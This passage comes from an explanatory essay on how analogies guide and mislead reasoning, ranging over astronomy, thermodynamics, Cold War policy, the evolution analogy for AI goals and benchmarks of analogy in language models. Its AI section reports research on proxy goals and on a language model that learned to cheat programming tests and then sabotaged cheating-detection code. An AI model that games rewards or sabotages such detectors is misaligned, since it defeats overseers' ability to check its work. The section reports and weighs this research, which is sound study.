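where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 seconds of arc per orbit. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 seconds. Uranus is about 50 times further from the sun and takes 84 years to go round, so its total is only about 0.002 seconds per century.

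Both of Le Verrier's arguments therefore depended on Newton's theory being accurate enough for the planet in question, which it was for Uranus but not for Mercury. Nobody could have known this in 1859, and after the success with Neptune, it was reasonable to look for another hidden planet.

But astronomers could check whether Vulcan existed, since a planet that close to the sun should sometimes pass in front of it and might also be visible during a total eclipse. They searched for decades, and none of the reported sightings held up. These failures should have made them steadily less confident in Vulcan, even without a better theory.

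The rival explanation was that Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong. Before Neptune was discovered, the astronomer George Airy had wondered whether the law failed slightly at the distance of Uranus. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity could account for Mercury's motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall was right to suspect Newton's law, although his replacement was wrong. Finding one hidden planet was not much evidence about which explanation would work the next time.

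### Heat as a fluid

An analogy that has worked for years can be hard to give up. The theory that heat is a fluid worked for the spread of heat through a metal bar and for mixtures. Mixing a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram at 20°C gives water at about 50°C, as if the hot water had passed some of its fluid to the cold.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the theory that heat is a fluid to explain steam engines. He compared the heat in an engine to water turning a wheel.

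| Water wheel (source) | Heat engine (target) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls from a high place to a low one | Heat passes from a hot place to a cold one | Yes |
| A bigger drop gets more work from the same water | A bigger temperature difference gets more work from the same heat | Yes, in an ideal engine with a fixed cold temperature |
| All the water comes out at the bottom | All the heat comes out at the cold end | No |

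Carnot correctly concluded that the two temperatures limit how much work any engine can get from a given amount of heat. But some of the heat turns into work, so an engine releases less heat than it takes in. For example, an ideal engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin (temperatures measured from absolute zero) turns 40 of every 100 joules of heat into work and releases the other 60.

Something else does come out in the same amount as it goes in. If we divide each quantity of heat by its temperature, we get

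100 ÷ 500 = 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2

The physicist Rudolf Clausius later named this quantity entropy. In an ideal engine, entropy corresponds to the water better than heat does, so the problem with Carnot's analogy was more its mapping than its source.

To catch the mistake, someone had to measure the heat entering and leaving an engine. This was difficult in the 1820s because engines turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, so the missing heat was easy to overlook. But Count Rumford had already reported in 1798 that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the work continued, which is hard to explain if the metal contains a fixed supply of fluid. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat, and after that there was no good reason to treat heat as a conserved fluid in an engine.

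### Finding what the analogy predicts

The comparison between hydrogen's light and musical notes was less fruitful, though it did lead to the discovery of a numerical pattern. In 1871 Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were high harmonics of a single note, but the fourth line did not fit.

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that covers all four. In modern terms, the frequencies are proportional to

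1/4 − 1/n²

where n is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

| n | 1/4 − 1/n² | Multiplied by 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/36 | 20 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 27 |
| 5 | 21/100 | 30.24 |
| 6 | 2/9 | 32 |

Stoney's ratios were correct, but they weren't evidence of harmonics. Balmer's formula gives a fraction for every line, and any set of fractions can be written as a ratio of whole numbers if the numbers can be large enough. With the fourth line included, the ratio is 500 : 675 : 756 : 800. The formula subtracts one fraction from another because each line's frequency depends on the difference between two energy levels, whereas a note from a string comes from a single vibration.

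The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a case in which the analogy broke down and discoveries followed. It contrasts this case with the historian Nancy Stepan's warning that a misleading analogy can survive because it leads people to "construct… data that conform to it". Stepan studied nineteenth-century scientists who compared women to supposedly inferior races. The comparison affected which features they measured, such as skulls and brains, and which results they thought important.

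The search for harmonics carried a similar risk. Some elements have hundreds of spectral lines or more, so anyone who looks for pairs in whole-number ratios will find some by chance. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster calculated how many such ratios to expect by chance, compared this with the measured spectra, and found no convincing sign of harmonics. He suspected that an unknown law produced harmonic ratios only in special cases, and Balmer's formula for hydrogen turned out to be such a law. Schuster's check needed only published measurements and some arithmetic, so others could have made it earlier.

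That kind of check would have been less help to the scientists Stepan studied. Schuster could compare the ratios with chance because the spectra already included lines that didn't fit. If an analogy determines what people measure, they may never collect the results that would count against it. Somebody who doubts the analogy then has to help choose the measurements. The scientists Stepan studied could have asked such people, including women, but seldom did.

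## How do analogies mislead in public argument and policy?

Someone who compares a foreign dictator to Hitler can't test the analogy the way Schuster tested for harmonics, by comparing published spectra with what chance would produce. There are only a few earlier crises to learn from, and a government can try only one policy at a time, so nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. The speaker has also often chosen the comparison for the conclusion it leads to.

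The debate before the 1991 Gulf War shows the pattern. Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, had occupied Kuwait. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) describes how Americans who wanted to fight called Saddam another Hitler, while those who didn't warned of another Vietnam. Both comparisons were in the news every day, so people didn't have to recall one themselves and only had to decide which to trust.

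### Details that shouldn't matter

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science students what the United States should do in an invented crisis where an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The students read versions that differed only in details that should have made no difference. Some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that the briefing was in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read that the refugees were in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the Secretary of State during the Vietnam War. The students whose version recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention.

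In the Karla experiment, surface similarity affected which stories people remembered, but they could still tell that the superficially similar stories were poor guides. Here it affected the advice itself. The study used few students, and they had no responsibility for the outcome, but experience may not offer much protection. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

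### If Saddam is Hitler, who is George Bush?

Spellman and Holyoak studied how people interpreted the comparison of Saddam Hussein to Hitler. On the first two days of the Gulf War, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to match President Bush and four countries with people and countries from the Second World War. Of the 122 who tried, 41 found no match for Bush, the United States or both. The main analysis covers the 42 who gave a usable set of answers.

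Bush can sensibly be matched with either Winston Churchill or Franklin Roosevelt. Like Churchill, he led the early opposition to the aggressor, which makes the America of 1991 correspond to Britain. But he was also an American president, like Roosevelt, which makes America correspond to itself. Of the 42 students, 21 chose Roosevelt and America, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain. Only 8 separated the leader from the country. The choice also affected other matches. Among students who had an answer for Saudi Arabia, half of those who matched America with itself chose Britain, but none of those who matched America with Britain did.

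In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four three-paragraph histories of the war, all accurate but emphasising different leaders and countries. The table covers the students who gave one answer each for Bush and America and whose answers were a leader and that leader's country.

| The history emphasised | Chose Roosevelt and America | Chose Churchill and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and America | 11 | 1 |
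| Roosevelt and Britain | 6 | 1 |
| Churchill and America | 1 | 11 |
| Churchill and Britain | 2 | 11 |

Only 6 other students gave single answers that split the pair, even though two of the histories encouraged it. This supports the view that people map whole systems. It also shows that an advocate can change an analogy without saying anything false about the source. A few sentences about Churchill led students to compare America to the country that resisted from the start, rather than the one that sent supplies and joined late. Spellman and Holyoak didn't report whether this changed anyone's opinion of the war, and they had told the students to accept the comparison with Hitler.

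### How much does an analogy persuade?

A single word may be enough to suggest an analogy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a report about rising crime in an imaginary city and asked what the city should do. In one experiment, half the reports called crime a beast ravaging the city and half called it a virus. Among those who read "beast", 71 per cent proposed more enforcement, such as extra police, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". Most people said the crime statistics had influenced them, but the statistics were the same in both versions. In another experiment, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no effect, which suggests that it works by shaping how people understand the facts that follow.

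Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to repeat the result in four experiments, adding a version with no metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect on people's choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime policy had shifted, so the old list of answers no longer measured the difference well. They found the effect again with an updated list. They may be right, but an effect that depends this much on the list of answers is probably small, and 17 percentage points is best treated as a high estimate.

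The evidence on explicit historical comparisons is stronger. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president responding to a foreign crisis. When the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought it was the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as the advice of experts.

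So analogies do persuade, but they have no special power to do so. People may also respond to a badly chosen one. Blair and colleagues point out that the same technique could win support for an unwise policy, and they suggest that an analogy may sway even people unfamiliar with the earlier event. Outside a survey, though, an opponent can answer with a rival analogy, as happened in 1991.

### Did analogies take America into Vietnam?

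Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say America went to war in 1991 over an analogy. But leaders may instead decide for other reasons and then look for a comparison to sell the decision. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, tried to distinguish between these explanations for the decisions of 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South. Three earlier events dominated the discussion.

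| Event | What happened | What it suggested about Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went on to take more | Giving way now will lead to a bigger war later |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American-led troops saved the South from a northern invasion, but China entered the war when they pushed far into the North | Troops can save South Vietnam, provided they don't provoke China |
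| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese forces defeated a besieged French garrison, and France gave up the war | A Western army is likely to lose |

Khong argued that officials use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what to do. An analogy also suggests whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right, and what dangers it carries.

Khong checked whether officials also used the analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. Declassified papers showed that they did, in meetings and memos, and senior officials he interviewed confirmed that the comparisons had mattered to them. Khong also asked whether the analogies could explain the exact option Johnson chose. The desire to contain communism explains why America fought, but it would explain a much harsher campaign equally well. The Korean analogy explains the actual choice better,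 because it favoured sending troops while avoiding anything that might bring in China.

The use of analogies in private is weaker evidence than it looks, since officials also need to persuade one another. The match with the chosen option is better evidence, but Johnson's restraint has other possible explanations, such as his wish to protect his domestic programme from a costly, open mobilisation. The political scientist Gavan Duffy criticised Khong for giving too much weight to what individual decision-makers thought. Khong (2002), in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, answered that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain, and Duffy (2003), in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, continued the dispute. Khong makes a good case that the Korean analogy helped determine how America fought, but it is much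 harder to know whether America would have stayed out if nobody had thought of Korea or Munich.

Two of President Johnson's advisers could each find the flaws in the other's analogy for Vietnam. In October 1964 George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, warned in a long memo that South Vietnam was not South Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and the enemy had sent an army openly across a border. Ball himself compared America's position to that of the defeated French, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied with a memo listing ways in which the two differed.

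### Neustadt and May's lists

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials use history better. Blair and colleagues note that May had found in earlier work that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind and don't test it. The book advises officials to make lists before they discuss what to do. They first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then, for each analogy somebody raises, they list the similarities and differences. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the aim was to slow the "plunge toward action". The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, written for military planners, adds that the lists shift attention from what to do to what the problem is.

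Here is how the lists might have looked in the middle of 1965, with Korea as the analogy.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | South Vietnam's army is losing ground; the North is sending men and supplies |
| Unclear | How much support the rebels have in the South; what would bring China in |
| Presumed | The North will give up if America inflicts enough damage |
| Likenesses | A divided country; a communist North with Chinese support; a South that depends on America |
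| Differences | No open invasion at the start; no stable government in the South; no mandate from the United Nations |

The "presumed" list may be the most useful, because people seldom notice what they take for granted. The New York Review of Books retells one of Neustadt and May's examples, from 1979, when the Carter administration learned of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Officials presumed without asking that it had just arrived, and treated it as a provocation, but it had been there for many years. Because of the uproar, a nuclear arms treaty lost much of its support in the Senate, and Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

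May, Neustadt and Zelikow's Harvard course *Reasoning from History* (1996) had students practise this kind of sorting on official records from the Johnson years. But the case for the method rests mostly on decisions it might have improved, not on comparisons between officials who used it and officials who didn't.

A list of differences also doesn't show which ones matter, because that depends on the conclusion being drawn. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses the comparison between Ukraine and Czechoslovakia in 1938 and points out that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. This difference is critical if the conclusion is that standing up to the aggressor is safe, but matters much less if it is only that a concession will invite further demands. An official therefore has to check each inference separately. Comparing several cases also helps, and the political scientist Alexander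 George warned against drawing lessons from just one.

### Evolution and the goals of AI systems

A current argument about AI depends almost entirely on the single case of human evolution. Natural selection favored reproductive success, yet people use contraception, adopt children and spend their lives on mathematics. By analogy, training an AI system to do one thing may produce a system that pursues something else.

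| Evolution (source) | AI training (target) |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm |
| Reproductive success | The score that training increases |
| A human being | The trained system |
| Wanting food, sex and status | Whatever goals the system acquires |
| Modern life, with contraception | Situations that differ from training |

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made the argument carefully in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour in the situations that arise in training. The system might therefore acquire a proxy, a goal that correlates with high scores in training but not elsewhere.

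They also explained why a system might end up pursuing a proxy instead of the intended goal. A baby that cared only about reproductive success would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having descendants. Disliking pain is much quicker and leads to nearly the same behaviour. A training process that favours simple or fast calculations could favour proxies for the same reason. This explanation would make sense even to someone who had never heard of evolution, so the analogy illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

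Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, drew a bolder conclusion from human evolution. Human intelligence developed in small groups of hunter-gatherers but proved general enough to put people on the Moon. The link between what people want and reproductive success held up much less well. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations in the same way, but not its good behaviour. He argues that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which push any capable system towards the truth, but nothing similar pushes it towards the goals its developers wanted. He expects the change to be abrupt and calls it the "sharp left turn".

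#### Pope's objections

AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and related essays that evolution and AI training differ in the ways that matter for the analogy.

Evolution changes genes, which only set up a brain's wiring and its basic rewards. The brain then learns for decades, and natural selection never adjusts what it has learned. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that acts. Pope therefore considers AI training closer to a person's learning during their lifetime, and people usually come to value things connected with what rewarded them.

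He also denied that modern humans are ancient humans placed in a new environment. People who love ice cream grew up eating it, so they learned to like it. In his terms, ancient and modern people come from two separate training runs with different data, so comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

Pope's last objection concerned the abrupt leap in human abilities. For most of human history, nearly everything a person learned died with them. Once culture let people pass on what they knew, their abilities could grow enormously while their genes hardly changed. AI developers already train their systems on humanity's accumulated writing, so AI can't make a similar leap by starting to inherit knowledge. Pope still thought AI progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems did AI research, but said evolution was no evidence for this.

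#### What the defenders can keep

Defenders of the analogy reply that the two processes don't need to match in detail. Evolution is one example of a process that selected hard for one result and produced minds that want other things. AI training also selects by results, and developers can't tell what a system's goals are from its score. In a 2023 reply to Pope, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a leap like the human one could happen another way, for instance once AI systems build on each other's work.

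The two sides are partly defending and attacking different inferences, which depend on different features of evolution.

| Inference about AI | What it depends on in the source | Does AI training share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A system can acquire a goal other than the one trained for | Selection acts on results, and several goals can produce the same results | Yes |
| Its behaviour will go wrong in new situations | A finished system moves to a new environment | Yes, but Pope doubts that humans are an example |
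| Its abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour | Culture released learning that selection had been unable to pass on | Mostly not |
| It will probably acquire a harmful goal | How often such mismatches happen | Unknown; humans are a single case |

The first inference survives Pope's objections. It meets Bartha's test because the source contains a connection that could also hold in the target. But it shows only that a mismatch is possible, and public arguments often jump from that possibility to the claim in the last row. The third inference loses most of its support unless its defenders can name another mechanism, as Mowshowitz tried to do. In that case, the support comes from the mechanism rather than from evolution.

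#### Evidence from trained systems

Unlike a president in 1965, AI researchers can run experiments on the target of their analogy. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well but was not pursuing the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common, a remedy that has no counterpart in human evolution.

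That program was small and its "goal" was simple, but *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment with a large language model. The researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating earned a high score. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

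Much of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it still cheated. Defenders of the analogy can point out that rewarding the same behaviour led to different dispositions, so the rewarded behaviour alone did not determine what the model learned. Pope's side can answer that the outcome depended on how the model interpreted its instructions, and genes have no instructions to interpret.

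Experiments like these are better evidence than evolution that training can go wrong in this way, and they show what makes it more or less likely. Because the researchers arranged the conditions so that the problem could appear, 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary training produces it. Soares's abrupt leap is harder to test because it concerns systems more capable than those researchers can study now. People still argue for it from evolution, although Pope's objections damage that inference most.

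## How well do AI systems map an analogy they are given?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can take many of the tests that psychologists designed for people. In the tests described here, the researcher supplies both the source and the target, so the model only has to map one onto the other and carry the inference over. A model's high score is harder to interpret than a person's because the model was trained on much of the text on the internet, which may have included the test problem.

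### Applying a rule or recalling an answer

A model asked to change *ijk* in the way that *abc* changed to *abd* might answer *ijl*. It may have worked out the rule, or it may only have continued a familiar pattern, since Hofstadter's letter puzzles, the kind Copycat solves, have been in print since the 1980s and the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training text.

A counterfactual task keeps the rule and changes the materials. Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model should do about as well on the altered task as on the usual one if its procedure is general, but worse if its procedure is tailored to the usual conditions. They tested four models of the time on tasks such as deduction, programming and drawing. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but their skill depended partly on the familiar conditions.

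For letter puzzles, the usual alteration is to scramble the alphabet. Here is one that several studies have used:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, what does *p d i c* become?

1. Only the last letter of the source changes, from *t* to *n*.
2. In this alphabet *n* comes straight after *t*, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. Both *b f z t* and *p d i c* are runs of neighbouring letters, so *t* corresponds to *c*.
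4. The letter after *c* is *s*, which gives *p d i s*.

A wrong answer can also reveal the solver's mistake. Someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will answer *p d i d*, and someone who takes the rule to be "change the last letter to *n*" will answer *p d i n*.

A model that wasn't reciting could still score lower on the scrambled version, because an unfamiliar alphabet also makes the problem harder. Careful studies therefore give people the same problems and check separately that the model can do the simple parts, such as naming the next letter.

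### GPT-3 against the students

The dispute over letter puzzles began with models that are now long out of date, and its first two rounds are history. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with students in Los Angeles. (This is the same Keith Holyoak who studied the tumour problem.) One of their tests was a set of number puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices. In this example, the task is to fill in the empty cell:

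| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 6 |
| 1 5 | 6 3 | ? |

The third cell in each row combines the digits of the first two, so the answer is 1 5 6 3. Webb and colleagues invented this format, so GPT-3 could not have trained on it. GPT-3 beat the average score of 40 students on every type of matrix problem, although the best student got everything right. It also beat the average score of 57 students on letter puzzles.

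GPT-3 did less well on stories. Using the materials from the Karla experiment, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 and the students which of two new stories was the better analogy to a first one. Both new stories shared the first one's main events, but only one shared its pattern of causes. The students clearly did better than GPT-3, whose choices were not reliably better than chance when the new stories had different characters and settings from the first. GPT-4 did better in an early trial.

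Another test separated mapping an analogy from applying it. GPT-3 read about a genie who moves jewels from one bottle to another, then had to devise a way to move gumballs between two bowls using a walking cane, a cardboard tube and other objects. It could list the main correspondences when asked, but most of its plans made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues blamed GPT-3's poor grasp of physical objects, which seems right, since the mapping was correct.

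### Scrambled letters and moved blanks

Hodel and West soon objected that the letter puzzles used to test GPT-3 were too close to familiar material. In their *Response* (2023), they scrambled the alphabet and spaced the letters further apart. GPT-3 then did poorly on most types of puzzle, while people still did well.

Melanie Mitchell, one of the designers of Copycat, and Martha Lewis tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols. They also altered the number matrices by putting the blank in a random cell or replacing digits with symbols.

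| | Simplest letter puzzles, all alphabets | Original matrices | Blank in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 81% | 48% | 79% |

On the simplest letter puzzles, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet was altered, especially when it was made of symbols. GPT-4 was always right when Lewis and Mitchell asked it for the next letter in an altered alphabet, so the models weren't simply confused by the new alphabets. The human advantage shrank on harder puzzles, such as those where the target also ran backwards. On puzzles with one such complication, people solved 36 per cent and GPT-4 27 per cent.

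Replacing the digits in the matrix problems with symbols made almost no difference to the models' accuracy, which is odd if they were relying on familiar material. Moving the blank lowered their accuracy much more. A likely reason is that these models produce text in order, so they can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as they were trained to do, but have to go back to fill one in the middle.

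In the story test, GPT-4 chose the correct story 18 times out of 18 when it came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People chose correctly 78 per cent of the time whether the correct story came first or second. Lewis and Mitchell also reworded the correct stories, whose sentences had often paralleled those of the source story. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70 per cent, but 18 stories are too few to show whether the rewording affected the models more than people.

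### Was the trouble only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024; journal version 2025). They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting along a list. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and did about as well as people, but it did much worse without code.

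The listed errors imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems when the relevant letters were next to each other and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart. In one type of problem with the wider spacing, it solved only 1 of 10. That was also the only one of the ten where it used code to measure the spacing, which supports the counting explanation.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They pointed out that solving the problem above requires knowing only which letter follows which, not that *b* is the sixth letter, and that GPT-4 had passed a check of this knowledge. Their reply is good for problems where the letters are adjacent, but weaker where they are two apart.

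Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning, so working through the steps may have helped as much as counting did. Either way, GPT-4 could find the rule and apply it to unfamiliar material if it had a way to keep track, and it explained its correct answers accurately.

Scores also depend on which answers count as errors. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the task is to change *h r q a j* in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives *j r q a h*. But swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well and gives *h a q r j*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. The share was similar for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

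### The scrambled alphabet in 2026

The models in this dispute answered immediately unless someone let them do otherwise, whereas newer models usually reason at length first. Donvito and Lieto noted that nobody had systematically tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor, but researchers have since begun to. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five models in November, with 1,200 problems per configuration.

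| Model | Adjacent letters | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |
| People, in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 made 5 mistakes in 600 problems with adjacent letters and 16 in 600 with the wider spacing. Long and colleagues don't list a code tool among its settings, so it may have solved the problems by reasoning at length, without running code. With adjacent letters, it scored 89 per cent at low effort and 99 per cent at high effort.

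Not every model succeeded. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the spacing widened and fell below the human figure, though that is a modest standard because it comes from people recruited online for a ten-minute test. GPT-5.4 ran at a high computing setting while the others ran at their defaults, so the ranking applies to these settings and may not reflect the models' best performance.

Several models had the most trouble repairing a sequence with one letter out of place. With the wider spacing, GLM-5.3 solved 7 per cent of these problems and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 per cent. Some of their errors may have come from reading the puzzle differently. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell that uses the ordinary alphabet, the task is to change *h i r k l* in the same way that *b f g h i* was changed to *e f g h i*. The intended answer is *h i j k l*, but "change the first letter to *e*" also fits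 and gives *e i r k l*. In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code missed all 20 problems of this type, but 16 of its answers fitted another valid rule. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scores don't show how often this happened.

A bigger worry is that all 1,200 problems use the same reordered alphabet. Counterfactual tasks depend on new materials, and this alphabet has been public since 2023. There is no evidence that GPT-5.4 had trained on the problems, but a new alphabet would remove the doubt. Researchers could easily use a different one for every problem, since 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

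### Matching stories by plot

Stories are closer to the analogies people use in ordinary life than letter puzzles, which have few objects and one simple rule. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short story and had them score 20 others for how closely their plots matched it. Two stories counted as a match if they illustrated the same proverb. In one matching pair, one story is about somebody looking back on the hardships of starting a business, and the other is about a young village presenter who grows stronger with each obstacle. Some of the 20 stories resembled the given story only on the surface.

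The main measure was mean average precision. Suppose two of the 20 stories match the starting story and a model ranks them first and fourth. The proportion of correct stories is 1 of 1 at the first match and 2 of 4 at the second, so the average precision is the mean of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the starting stories, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

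| Model | Mean average precision | Chance of ranking a match above a non-match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

The last column shows how poor 0.35 is, since random guessing would give 50 per cent. McGovern and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the Llama models' internal activity to check whether the models held information about the plots that didn't appear in their answers. The classifiers also scored about 0.35, so better prompting alone would probably not have helped much.

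The two large models clearly detect shared plots in stories with different surface details, which GPT-3 could not reliably do. But they may have done this by recognising the proverb behind each story and comparing the proverbs, rather than by mapping one story onto the other part by part. People seem to do something similar when they have a familiar category for a plot, so the method is legitimate, but it leaves open how well the models would do on plots that have no proverb. The study also has no human scores for comparison.

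### Grid puzzles

The best-known tests of abstract reasoning in AI are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by removing the top and bottom shapes. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The example pairs are the source and the new grid is the target, so the solver is again given the analogy.

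The first set, ARC-AGI-1, was hard for AI systems for several years, but the best models now solve most of it. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on its private test in results released on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. The puzzles were hidden from the entrants, so nobody could have memorised the answers. But the contestants built their systems for this kind of puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence of what a general language model can do.

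ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small interactive games that have no stated rules or goal. Its scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software, which lets a model choose what notes to keep. An October 2026 EconoTimes report says the same model reached 99.9 per cent with an adapter for its provider's own system. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with such an adapter by December.

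OpenAI had already found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, scored much higher once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense it when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). As with code and the scrambled alphabet, a low score was partly due to something other than reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is also less direct evidence about mapping than the older puzzles. A player has to discover what the game is before there is anything to map, so exploration and planning affect the score too.

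### Right answer, wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models from that year to state their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside.

In one puzzle, the solver should pick the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each colour as a number, which the designers meant only as a label. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it relied on a surface feature that happened to agree with the structure, so it would fail if somebody recoloured the grid.

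OpenAI's o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 per cent of its correct grids, compared with about 7 per cent for people. These figures aren't fully comparable, because people saw pictures without the numbers that could suggest an unintended rule, and about 19 per cent of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. When given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29 per cent. Scores can therefore understate or overstate how well a model grasps a rule.

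Those models are no longer current, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer ones in a different way. Somebody who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. They therefore took the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and added five further tasks for each:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
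- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it

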